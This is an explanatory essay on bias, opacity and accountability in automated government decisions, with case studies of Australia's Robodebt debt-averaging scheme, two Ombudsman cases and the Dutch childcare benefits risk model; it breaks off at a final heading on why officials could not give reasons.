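# Bias, opacity and accountability when AI systems make coercive political decisions

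## What makes an automated political decision coercive, biased, opaque or unaccountable

An automated decision system is software that decides a person's case or provides output to the official who decides it. Governments now use such systems in policing, welfare, border control and the allocation of public resources, as Eduardo Albrecht describes in The Global Observatory's *Political Machines* (2025). Some apply a short formula, while others are language models, the technology behind chatbots, which can produce a page of reasons along with an answer.

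Suppose a woman on a work visa gets a letter from the immigration ministry cancelling her visa and giving her 28 days to leave, after which officers may detain and deport her. When she calls to ask why, the official can see only that her risk is marked "high". She asks who made the decision. The official only sent the letter. His manager says the assessment came from the software, and the company that sold the software says the ministry sets the policy, but she still has to leave.

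The decision is coercive because the ministry can carry it out whether or not she agrees. It is opaque because nobody can tell her the reason for it, and unaccountable because nobody is required to give her one. It may also be biased, if the software rates people from her country as riskier than they are, but she has no way of finding out.

### Coercion and the refusal of a benefit

Philosophers have understood coercion in two main ways, which Anderson's *Coercion as enforcement* contrasts. The enforcement approach centres on force and on threats that rest on force, while the pressure approach centres on using threats to change what someone chooses to do. Anderson defends the enforcement approach as more fundamental for law and politics. It also suits automated decisions better, because the ministry in the example has made a decision about the woman and has officers to carry it out, and is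 not trying to influence her choices.

A coercive decision is one that the state can enforce without the person's agreement. Detention, removal and the recovery of a debt from someone's wages all qualify. This definition draws on two older ones in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*. For the legal theorist Hans Kelsen, law differs from other social orders because officials may carry out its acts against a person's will, by physical force if the person resists. He counted the detention of suspects and the confiscation of property among such acts. J. R. Lucas likewise looked to whether a decision takes effect however stubbornly the person objects.

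When the state refuses a benefit, it withholds something without using force, but the effect on a person's life can be as great as that of coercion. American law has recognised this since 1970, when the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* required a hearing before an agency stops welfare payments. The agency must give timely notice with detailed reasons and let the recipient confront adverse witnesses and argue the case in person before the decision-maker. The Court was concerned that stopping aid during a dispute may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits" (text in Constitutional Law Reporter, 2015). Benefit decisions therefore call for safeguards similar to those for coercive decisions, even where the state uses no force. A refusal to pay next month's benefit is not coercive in Kelsen's sense, but a demand to repay last year's benefit is coercive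 if the state can seize wages to enforce it.

### Fixed rules, risk scores and language models

A rule-based system applies rules that people wrote rather than learning them from data. A typical rule stops a payment when recorded income passes a limit. Parliament or the ministry chooses the goal and the limit, the system applies the rule to the facts in the person's file, and the output usually settles the case. The weak point is the translation of policy into code. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, point out that programmers make mistakes and that, when a policy is too vague to code, they fill the gaps themselves and in effect make policy. Software also accepts only the facts it has fields for. In one automated assessment for state-provided care, the form asked about foot problems,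 and the assessor recorded none because the person was an amputee.

A risk score is a number, usually learned from past cases, that estimates how likely a person is to offend, make an error or commit fraud. The agency, or a company it hires, picks a target, which is an outcome in the old records such as a new arrest within two years. A statistical procedure then finds which recorded features are associated with that outcome and how much weight to give each. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe that officials who commission a score argue, if at all, over the target rather than over the criteria and weights, as they would if they wrote the rule themselves. The training data, meaning the past examples from which the system learns, are whatever the agency happens to have kept. Someone must choose the threshold above which an investigator opens a file or a judge is told that the risk is high,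 and that choice depends on staffing and on how many mistaken investigations the agency will tolerate. Most risk scores are formally advisory, but the officials who receive them may not feel free to depart from them.

Many of the choices in a language model are made before an agency starts using it. A company trains the model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trains it further to follow instructions and prefer some kinds of answer to others. The agency adds a goal in ordinary prose, such as reading an asylum claim and assessing whether it is credible. There may be no numerical threshold, only the word "credible", and neither the agency nor the company may have defined what that requires. The model usually advises by producing a summary, a recommendation or a draft, but an official who signs forty drafts a day has handed over most of the decision.

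### Where bias enters

A system is biased when its errors or outcomes systematically disadvantage some group or interest. The bias can begin with the choice of target, the thing the system is built to predict. Barocas and Selbst (2015) explained this problem to the American commission on employment discrimination in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, which summarises the argument of their article *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016). An employer who wants software to find "good" applicants must first define "good" in measurable terms, and each definition may affect groups differently. Their examples come from hiring, but a police force faces the same problem when it uses arrest records to predict crime. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and officers are selective about whom they arrest for the crimes they do see, so a score trained on arrests partly predicts what the police will do.

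An algorithm can have a bad target because of its owners' goals as well as through technical error. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan discuss an American healthcare algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting their costs. Black patients cost less than equally ill patients of other races because of disparities in who sought and received care, so the algorithm underestimated how much they would benefit. The usual explanation is that the developers chose a poor proxy for medical need, but the healthcare system may simply have wanted to reduce costs. In that case the software did what its owners wanted, and the objection is to their goal. The same ambiguity applies to any state system that predicts what is easy to measure.

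Training a system on past cases can also bias its decisions. An agency's files may cover an unrepresentative set of people. A fraud office that has mostly investigated one district will have found most of its fraud there, and a model trained on its files will direct investigators back to that district. The system may also learn from earlier officials' judgements, which are treated as the correct answers. Barocas and Selbst give the example of an employer who has consistently rejected applicants with degrees from women's colleges or historically black colleges. Software trained on those decisions learns to repeat them, and it would learn a visa officer's bias in the same way. Records may also contain enough detail to classify most people accurately but too little for a minority whose lives follow a different pattern.

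Bias can also enter through proxies, which are recorded features that stand in for something else. Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would quit, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. It dropped the feature, knowing that residential segregation could make distance a proxy for race. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, Cofone argues that blocking a protected category rarely protects the group, because other information takes its place. He adds that designers have to ignore race if they must not treat people differently by it, but have to look at it if they must avoid racially unequal results. Barocas and Selbst distinguish models that discriminate because they are not accurate enough from models that are "too good" and pick up real inequalities, which earlier injustice may have produced. Better data can make the first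 kind more accurate, but it does nothing about the inequalities that the second kind picks up.

The threshold can change who gets hurt without any change to the model. Take an invented score from 0 to 100 and two groups, each with 1,000 people who have done nothing wrong. With the threshold at 70, the system flags 50 of the innocent people in one group and 100 in the other. With the threshold at 50, it flags 200 and 300. The false positive rate, the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the system wrongly flags, has risen from 5 and 10 per cent to 20 and 30 per cent, and the gap between the groups has doubled from 5 percentage points to 10. An official changed one number, perhaps because the office had hired more investigators. (Whether a gap in false positives is the right measure of unfairness is itself in dispute.)

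Bias can also enter language models through value alignment, in which developers deliberately train values into them. If a developer rewards answers that put public order ahead of family unity, the model may favour public order across thousands of deportation files, even though no statute or ministerial instruction states that preference. Fixed rules avoid the problems of training data because they aren't learned, but a legislator can still write a proxy for a protected trait into a rule.

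### Three sources of opacity

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical knowledge, and computation too complex for human reasoning. The distinction is useful because a remedy for one may not reduce the others.

Secrecy means that an explanation exists but somebody is withholding it. An agency may hide a fraud score so that cheats cannot learn to evade it, or a company may claim its formula as a trade secret. The affected person needs a legal means of obtaining the information, such as a duty of disclosure or a court order. If publishing the code would help cheats, an independent inspector can read it in confidence.

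Disclosure does not help someone who cannot understand what the agency discloses. If the ministry gave the woman in the example its full source code, she would not understand the decision any better, and her lawyer and the judge might not either. The remedy is to give her the help of court-appointed experts and trained tribunal staff, and a plain-language notice of the facts that counted against her.

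Neither of those remedies works against complexity. A large learned model combines so many features, through so many small numerical adjustments, that even an engineer with complete access may be unable to trace an output to a reason a person could follow. The agency can choose a simpler model, perhaps with some loss of accuracy. It can also test the system from outside, by changing one fact in a file and checking whether the output changes, or keep such models out of grave decisions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, calls in *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) for government systems that support consequential decisions to be interpretable, explainable and auditable. It judges that many of the most popular AI architectures do not meet these requirements.

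Outside testing has limits because a system's agreement with a competent official is weak evidence that it relies on the official's grounds. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe essay-marking software that could match human markers fairly well by rewarding sophisticated vocabulary, which good essays tend to contain, without assessing whether the essay made sense. Language models add a further problem because they supply a fluent reason on request, and that reason may not be a faithful explanation, one that matches what produced the output.

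### Four questions of accountability

An explanation does the woman little good if nobody with power over the ministry will listen to her reply. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum: the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This gives four questions to put to any automated decision: who must answer, to whom, for what, and with what consequence. (Bovens's own list ends by asking why the actor is under the obligation; the question about consequences comes from his definition.)

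The hardest question is often who must answer for a decision. Many people shape a policy before it takes effect, and they have often moved on, which makes decisions hard to trace to anyone. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Software adds more people, including the analyst who picked the target, the contractor who wrote the code, the manager who set the threshold and the company that trained the model. A forum can avoid the problem by holding the whole organisation liable or by making the minister answer for everyone below. Bovens thinks it morally better to judge each person by their own contribution, but someone must then work out who contributed what. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when nobody's contribution seems to merit blame.

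The choice of forum matters because different forums examine different conduct. A court asks whether the decision was lawful. An auditor may ask what the scheme cost and whether it worked, and a parliament may ask whether the minister misled it. The software company typically answers to the ministry under a contract, which gives no forum to a person whose visa is cancelled. Even where that person has a forum, an official may show that the procedure was followed without anyone having justified the procedure itself.

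Bovens's definition of accountability requires that the actor could face consequences, even if none are imposed, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. The consequences need not be punishments; an ombudsman who cannot fine anyone may still secure redress. Transparency alone is not accountability under this definition, because a ministry could publish all its code without anyone being entitled to question it.

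### The human official as the standard of comparison

If the state does not use software, an official decides. The official may be prejudiced, tired or careless, and may write down a reason that had little to do with the decision. Any criticism of an automated system is therefore a comparison with a human official. Defenders of automation argue that people's reasoning is opaque too, and that models are often demonstrably less biased than people.

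Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan accept much of this but reject the conclusion. They argue that high-stakes decisions have traditionally belonged to bureaucracies, which have written rules, divided roles and procedures for challenge because individual officials are unreliable. They cite the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who argues that institutions demand reasons precisely because human decision makers are inscrutable and prone to error. Officials' hidden motives therefore do not justify leaving automated decisions unexplained. Automated decisions should be compared with those of an official who works under rules, must give notice and can be overruled on appeal.

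Software has some advantages over human officials. It treats two people with the same recorded facts alike, regardless of which office handles the file or when. Building it can also force policymakers to make their priorities explicit. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan report research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on American housing authorities, which ranked veterans above households especially burdened by rent and seldom explained why. To build a predictive system, the authorities would have had to state what they were trying to achieve. But consistency is worth less when the rule is bad. A coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes is consistent but uses an irrelevant criterion. A human official who meets an amputee can also see that "no foot problems" is the wrong entry, and can say so if the job allows it.

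This argument is about institutions and does not measure error rates, so it cannot show whether a particular system does worse than the office it replaced. A lower error rate would not settle whether the state may use the system either, since *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) distinguishes whether decisions are fair from whether the decision-maker is entitled to make them. The comparison should also consider scale. One harsh official harms the people whose cases he handles, and a colleague or an appeal body may notice that his refusals differ from everyone else's. If software makes equally harsh decisions, it does so in every case, and there may be no milder official left to compare it with.

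## Robodebt: an unlawful debt formula in Australia and who answered for it

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system to recover what it believed were social security overpayments. Australians came to call it Robodebt. It was a simple rule-based system that did not learn from data, and its central calculation was a division by 26, the number of fortnights in a year.

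### How the formula produced a debt

In Australia, benefits for people on low pay or out of work depend on what they earn each fortnight. Recipients report those earnings to Centrelink, the government's benefits office, while the Australian Taxation Office holds their total employment income for the year. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people involved in Robodebt, sets out how the scheme compared the two records. The system spread the annual total evenly over the year's fortnights, checked that average against what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit, and treated any excess as undeclared income. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, invited the person to show that this was wrong, and demanded repayment if they could not or did not reply. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some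 people needed evidence of their pay from several years earlier.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefit with no earnings. Under rules invented to keep the arithmetic short, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. While on benefit, she correctly reports no earnings and receives the A$500 a fortnight she is due. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight, and the system applies that average to every fortnight, including those when she had no job. Earnings of A$1,000 are A$800 over the limit, which would cut her benefit by A$400, to A$100. The system therefore calculates that she was overpaid A$400 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefit, and the department demands A$5,200 that she does not owe.

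The same calculation would have been correct for a man who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, claimed the full benefit for 13 fortnights and declared no earnings. He would owe A$5,200. His annual income is the same as hers, so the tax record alone doesn't show which of them owes money. An average could give an official a reason to ask questions, but the department treated it as proof of a debt.

The formula was biased in that its false debts fell on people without a steady wage, although it did not use race, sex or any similar trait. Justice Murphy, who heard a class action over the scheme, wrote in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that many recipients have casual, part-time or intermittent work. He thought this should have been obvious to the officials and ministers in charge. The law professor Terry Carney writes in *Access to Welfare Justice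 after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) that government departments held data that contradicted the assumption of steady earnings.

### What automation added

The department had been matching tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. When the records disagreed, a compliance officer would usually contact the recipient and seek information from third parties. Witnesses told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that officers had long used averaging as a last resort, when a thorough search had not produced enough information. Under Robodebt, the department dropped the search and applied averaging to anyone who failed to respond. Carney thinks it is a stretch to call this automated decision-making, because it amounted to running an existing process without the people who had investigated and overseen it.

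Removing those people made the scheme's size possible. The department had the staff for fewer than 30,000 manual investigations a year, as the trade publication Information Age reports from the anti-corruption findings, but the proposal assumed about 867,000 interventions over three years, with expected savings of about A$1 billion. People came up with the bad inference and could have made the same mistake by hand, but the software allowed it to be repeated hundreds of thousands of times, with no officer looking for the payslip that would have disproved it.

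The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. A second Federal Court judge gave these figures when he approved a later settlement (Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). Carney, drawing on the public inquiry into the scheme, counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The decisions were coercive because the government could deduct the debts from later benefits, seize tax refunds or take money from bank accounts.

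### What happened to the people who received debts

Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, had just finished maternity leave in 2017 when Centrelink took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning, although she had already agreed to a payment plan. Her husband was earning A$45,000 a year as a welder, and the couple could not afford medical care for their sick daughter, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

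The court received other accounts in 2021, when 680 members of the class action filed objections to the first settlement. Many wrote that they felt ashamed at being branded welfare cheats, and some had contemplated suicide. One mother told the court that her son had killed himself after the government demanded a debt that, she said, he did not owe. The public inquiry later identified at least three suicides that appeared to result from debt notices, and its head, Catherine Holmes, was confident that there had been others (The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'*).

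Ministers had encouraged the public to think of recipients as cheats. In December 2016, as the scheme was expanding, the human services minister, Alan Tudge, said on television that the government would track down people with debts and that they might go to prison. Yet the evidence before the inquiry was that fraud in the benefits system was minuscule. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), published by a later government, reports both the threat and the evidence about fraud.

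### The legal defect and the warnings

Robodebt was unlawful because social security law tied a person's entitlement to their income in each fortnight, and a yearly average is not evidence of fortnightly income. Carney adds that the scheme reversed the burden of proof by making recipients disprove debts that the government would normally have to prove. In November 2019, the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in *Amato v Commonwealth*. The debt decision was "irrational" in the legal sense because no probative evidence supported it.

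The government knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015, a briefing paper went to Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister. According to the public inquiry, the paper recognised that the plan would need a change in the law. But the National Anti-Corruption Commission, citing the inquiry's findings, records that the proposal approved by a Cabinet committee in March 2015 disclosed neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle.

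By the end of 2016 critics were calling the scheme inaccurate and possibly unlawful, and the department paused it in January 2017. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry and concluded in April that the scheme complied with the law, and it resumed. The department had also hired the consultants PwC to advise on what had gone wrong, then told them not to deliver their final report. The National Anti-Corruption Commission attributes that instruction to a fear that the report would become public, since the minister had already seen its substance in a confidential presentation.

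According to Holmes's inquiry, the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality became apparent in early 2017, but the government chose to "double down". The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet cites about 220,000 reviews of recipients before 2017 and about 929,000 in the later phases, so most of the harm came after that point. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could reconsider benefit decisions, rejected averaging in many individual cases, but the scheme continued. The government ended it only after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging did not comply with the legislation.

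Recipients were poorly placed to make the legal argument themselves because the department kept the workings of the scheme secret. Some people who had won at the tribunal knew by February 2017 that automation was involved, but Carney notes that the details of the method remained obscure. Secrecy alone made the scheme opaque, since the formula was simple enough to check by hand.

### The settlements

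During a class action that began in November 2019, the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated by averaging income. In June 2021 Justice Murphy approved a settlement of A$112 million, on top of the government's promise to cancel the debts and refund what it had collected. He also declared such debt decisions invalid where the government had no other evidence of steady earnings. He called Robodebt "a massive failure of public administration", but found little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known it was unlawful, and remarked that a blunder is usually a more likely explanation than a conspiracy.

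New evidence from the public inquiry weakened that conclusion. The class action's lawyers appealed against their own settlement in 2024, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$548.5 million. Beach approved the agreement in June 2026 and set aside the 2021 orders. Of the new sum, A$475 million is for compensation, but A$35 million of that goes to the company that funded the litigation. The rest covers legal and administrative costs. People who developed a psychiatric illness because of the death of someone with a Robodebt can now claim too.

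Beach also let the claimants add a claim of misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that depends here on whether officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The parties settled, so he did not have to decide at a trial whether anyone had committed it. But he wrote that if the lack of a legal basis was not clear in March 2015, it certainly became clear by 2017.

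The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026). That money comes from public funds, so the settlements hold the state liable without making any individual official or minister pay.

### The Royal Commission and the corruption findings

The government that took office in 2022 set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, led by Holmes. In July 2023 she reported that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She accused two former ministers, Christian Porter and Stuart Robert, of making misleading statements to the media, and a third, Michael Keenan, of failing to satisfy himself that the scheme was legal. In a sealed chapter, she referred Morrison and five officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which investigates corruption in the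 federal government.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it. Its inspector found that the commission's head had mishandled a conflict of interest over one of them. A former High Court judge then reconsidered the decision and recommended an investigation. In March 2026 the NACC announced that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and cleared Morrison, Kathryn Campbell, Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino of corruption.

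Mark Withnell, a senior manager at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled officials of the Department of Social Services. In February 2015 he told them that the revised proposal would not involve averaging, although he knew averaging would be central to it, and he deleted the reference to averaging from the Cabinet document. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Among other things, she gave his office the false impression that the 2014 legal advice concerned a different scheme.

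Both findings concern deception of other parts of government, rather than corruption in sending false debts to the public. Under the National Anti-Corruption Commission's (NACC) statute, corrupt conduct includes breaches of public trust and conduct that could adversely affect the honest or impartial performance of official duties. An official who sincerely believes that an average proves a debt can do great harm without meeting that definition. The NACC agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of serious maladministration but distinguished this from corruption.

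Deception only partly explains how the scheme got through. By late March 2015, the two officials whom Withnell misled had realised that the proposal did involve averaging, but had come to accept the argument that this was no different in principle from the old practice of averaging as a last resort. Other officials honestly believed the same. The NACC blamed the compliance branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law, its failure to involve the department's lawyers properly, and a rushed timetable. It judged that competent independent legal advice would very likely have prevented Cabinet from approving the scheme without new legislation. If so, an honest department with the same timetable and no legal advice might have produced much the same debts.

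The two inquiries disagreed about Morrison. The Royal Commission held that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled. It said he should have asked why he was told in February that the plan needed legislation and in March that it did not. The NACC thought that ministers expected departments to settle such differences while developing a proposal, and could rely on the final version signed by the department heads. This proposal was one of 51 in his portfolio's budget submission. The NACC reasoned that if he had asked, officials would probably have told him that they now understood the scheme better and that it was lawful. By convention, ministers answer to parliament for their departments' failures even when they are not personally at fault, but the NACC examined only personal honesty and good faith.

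In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed the result. He wrote that officials had conceived the scheme, that it started after he had left the portfolio, and that he had followed departmental advice that turned out to be wrong. He also expressed his "deepest sympathy" to those the scheme had harmed.

De Somerville called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising". The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions in its investigation cannot be used as evidence in a criminal trial. An academic commentary, Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, explains that this limit comes with the commission's power to make people answer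 questions. Its larger criticism is that a minister can escape responsibility by saying that nobody advised him. That criticism is reasonable here, because the NACC's reasoning shifts responsibility from the minister to the two departments, and it found one official in each dishonest and several others merely mistaken.

### Two later cases in which the code departed from the law

Robodebt's formula was unlawful from the start, but an automated system can also become unlawful when the law changes. Since 2018, Australian jobseekers have had to complete set activities in return for income support, under rules called the Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF). An agency can suspend, reduce or cancel the payments of people who persistently fail to do so without a reasonable excuse. Between April 2022 and July 2024, the system cancelled payments automatically, without the oversight that the law required.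 The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025) that the agencies had not ensured that their processes and computer systems complied with amended legislation. He warned that losing income support could be catastrophic for recipients. The agencies paused the cancellations and accepted his seven recommendations.

The second case, in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), concerns a foreign citizen whom the report calls Mr D. He had applied for a protection visa, which Australia grants to refugees, and held a bridging visa in the meantime. The Department of Home Affairs refused the application, and he appealed to the tribunal. One division of the tribunal ruled in his favour and sent the case back to the department. Another division, handling his family's applications, then said it had no jurisdiction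 over him because the first had already dealt with his case.

Someone entered the second ruling in the department's records as a finding of no jurisdiction and left out the reason. Under the regulations, a bridging visa ends if the holder's appeal was not lawful, and that test depended on the reason for the ruling. Because the entry gave only the outcome, the system treated the appeal as unlawful and automatically cancelled Mr D's visa in October 2023, although his appeal had been lawful and he had won it.

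An official could have corrected this in minutes by reading the tribunal's decision, which Mr D's lawyer sent to the department. Instead, the department told him to apply for a new visa and rejected two applications, the first unlawfully and the second unreasonably. It also told him to stop making new complaints about it. His employer had suspended him, and the family went without income for over two months before a third application succeeded. The automated step caused the first error, but officials who would not check its output were responsible for most of the delay. The department accepted the Ombudsman's recommendations, including an apology and a review of its safeguards.

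### Reforms still unfinished

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. People would have a clear way to seek review of automated decisions, departments would explain in plain language how their systems work, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. It also recommended that the government consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions for fairness, bias and usability. The government accepted every recommendation, at least in principle, and committed to creating the legal framework.

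The government has largely completed the reforms that concern officials. By February 2026 it had introduced new requirements for legal advice on budget proposals and for cooperation with the Ombudsman, which address the kind of deception that the NACC found. The reforms of automation are further behind. In March 2026 a member of parliament was still calling for a legislated framework with mandatory transparency, safeguards and oversight (Chaney (2026), in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*). A 2022 law required the employment department to establish a Digital Protections Framework for jobseekers, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman found in August 2025 that the department had not done so.

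Carney, whose article covers the June 2026 settlement, thinks the transparency guarantees are still inadequate and that the workings of a new scheme could stay as secret as Robodebt's were. He accepts that the reforms have restored adequate ways for individuals to correct errors in their own cases, but he doubts that they deal adequately with errors that affect everyone at once. Only the courts stopped Robodebt, and they could do so because it was unlawful. Carney argues that under the rules in force before the reforms, a lawful scheme with all of Robodebt's other faults would probably have lasted until a change of government.

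## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: nationality as a risk factor

The Dutch tax authority used software to choose which parents its officials would investigate, whereas Robodebt's software calculated debts. The Dutch software learned from past cases to give each application for childcare benefit a risk score, and not having Dutch citizenship raised the score. During the 2010s the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

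The benefit, introduced in 2005, refunds part of the cost of registered childcare to parents who work or study. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a low-income household can get back up to 96 per cent of the cost and a high-income one 33.3 per cent. The tax authority pays in advance, often before it has checked the claim, and recovers any overpayment later. This makes the benefit easy to abuse. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report on the affair by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes a criminal gang that brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and then sent them home with some cash. The tax authority had focused increasingly on fraud since 2011, and this case strengthened that focus.

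### How the model scored an application

The tax authority began using its risk classification model in 2013 to find applications that were likely to contain errors. It trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications, and kept adding new ones. Training produced a scorecard, which listed several dozen features and the points for each. One feature was the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre. Each month the model scored every application from 0 to 1, with a higher score for those that looked more like past incorrect ones. Officials then checked the 100 highest-scoring applications by hand. (The authority also gave a slightly different account, in which officials in principle checked everything above 0.8 and then the next-highest scores.)

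Another feature was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The May 2018 scorecard labels the two values of the nationality field only 1 and 0. One value earned 8 points, as did a missing or unknown entry, and the other earned −1. The 8 points presumably went to non-Dutch applicants, because the head of the benefits division told the regulator that not being Dutch raised the risk. She added that citizenship alone could not produce a high score, because an application had to score on several features. This is a weak defence when officials check only the top 100. If two applications differ only in citizenship, their scores differ by nine points, which near the cut-off can decide which family officials investigate.

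Nationality has some bearing on eligibility, because foreigners qualify for the benefit only if they live in the country lawfully. But the model had no feature for lawful residence, or for whether an EU citizen had registered with a Dutch municipality. Its nationality feature only distinguished Dutch applicants from everyone else. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that this use of nationality was unnecessary, unlawful and discriminatory.

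Amnesty International goes further and argues that the feature shows that whoever designed or used the model assumed people of certain nationalities were more likely to commit fraud. Someone chose to include the field, but training determined how many points it contributed to the score. The score could therefore count against foreigners even if nobody involved believed that they cheat more, as long as officials had recorded more errors by foreigners in the past.

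### How selective checks confirm themselves

Officials find errors only in the applications they check. *Principes voor profilering* (2026), a report by the Dutch state commission against discrimination and racism (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme), warns that the data used to train predictive models reflects past selective checking. Using the models then produces more data of the same kind.

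Suppose groups A and B each submit 10,000 applications, and 5 per cent of the applications in each group contain an error. Officials distrust group A, so they check 2,000 of its applications and only 500 of group B's. They find 100 errors in A and 25 in B, and file every unchecked application as correct. The recorded error rate is then 1 per cent for group A and 0.25 per cent for group B. A model trained on those files will rate A as four times as risky, although both groups make errors at the same rate.

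If the agency divides the next 2,500 checks in proportion to that risk, it again checks 2,000 applications from group A and 500 from group B. It finds 100 errors in group A and 25 in group B, which seem to confirm the difference in risk. If it checks only the applications with the highest scores, all 2,500 checks may go to group A. Officials then find 125 errors there and miss all 500 in group B. Bias here means that two groups with equally accurate applications are not equally likely to be checked. This measure is simpler than the formal ones in dispute over the American risk score COMPAS.

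The agency could discover its mistake by counting errors per check. In the first round, the rate was 5 per cent for both groups (100 errors in 2,000 checks and 25 in 500). But this test fails if officials also examine the group they suspect more closely. An official who demands every contract and receipt from group A but skims group B's files will find more missing signatures in group A. Random checks, done the same way for everyone, avoid both problems.

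The strength of this loop in the Dutch model depends on how the tax authority chose and labelled its training examples. The authority did have a history of selective checks that could supply such examples. After a fraud alert involving 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality, about 98 per cent of whom had no connection to the alert.

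### What an investigation could cost a family

A high score could delay the payment while an official checked the application, but it was not itself a finding of fraud. The official often asked the parent for documents. If these were in order, the authority paid the benefit, including any arrears. But the official could label the parent a fraudster for even a small error. A missing signature on the childcare contract, or late payment of the parent's share of the cost, was enough for the authority to reclaim everything it had paid and stop all future payments.

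This rule hit poorer families hardest. For example, if two families each had a childcare bill of €20,000 and paid their own share late, a poorer family with a 96 per cent refund would have to repay €19,200, while a richer family with a 33.3 per cent refund would have to repay €6,660.

The authority also presumed intent or gross negligence, without checking, if a parent with a fraud label had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000. Both families in the example would meet that test and so would be unable to repay in instalments. Amnesty International describes parents who lost their jobs or homes after such repayment demands, and others whose marriages broke up.

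### How much of the harm came from the model

The model was only one way officials found people to investigate. They also searched the database by nationality, as in the Ghanaian case, and some referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest". Officials decided to run these searches, though software made them quick. The regulator found that this use of nationality was discriminatory too.

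Both methods ruined families only because of the rule that a small error forfeited the whole benefit. When parents challenged the rule, the Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, upheld the authority's strict reading of the law for years and changed course only in October 2019. The authority also had a financial reason to be harsh, because it was expected to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of detecting them.

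Amnesty International, which wrote its report to expose the algorithm, calls it "a small but important and underreported aspect" of the scandal. Press accounts are often less careful and blame the algorithm for the whole affair. Juerss, in *State Commission finds gov't failed to act against discrimination*, attributes the fraud accusations against thousands of families to the algorithm.

The model alone is unlikely to account for most of the victims. If officials checked 100 applications a month because of the model, they checked about 7,200 between 2013 and 2018, and some of those must have been in order. By the middle of 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. This comparison is rough, since the monthly number may have varied and the 0.8 threshold may have brought in more cases.

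The model made non-Dutch parents more likely to enter a process that punished small errors very severely, by reclaiming the whole benefit. The authority would still have investigated people by nationality and reclaimed whole benefits if it had not used the model. If it had reclaimed only the amount affected by an error, a family that the model selected unfairly would have faced a delay, some paperwork and a bill for that amount.

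In August 2021 the government told Amnesty that taking citizenship into account did not mean that nationality had been a risk factor. Amnesty replied that sorting people by whether they are Dutch is sorting them by nationality, even if the model treats all other nationalities alike. The government's argument is also hard to reconcile with its earlier position. In Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), the state secretary recalled that in July 2020 he had endorsed the regulator's conclusions, which included the finding that the model discriminated by nationality.

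### Why officials could not give reasons

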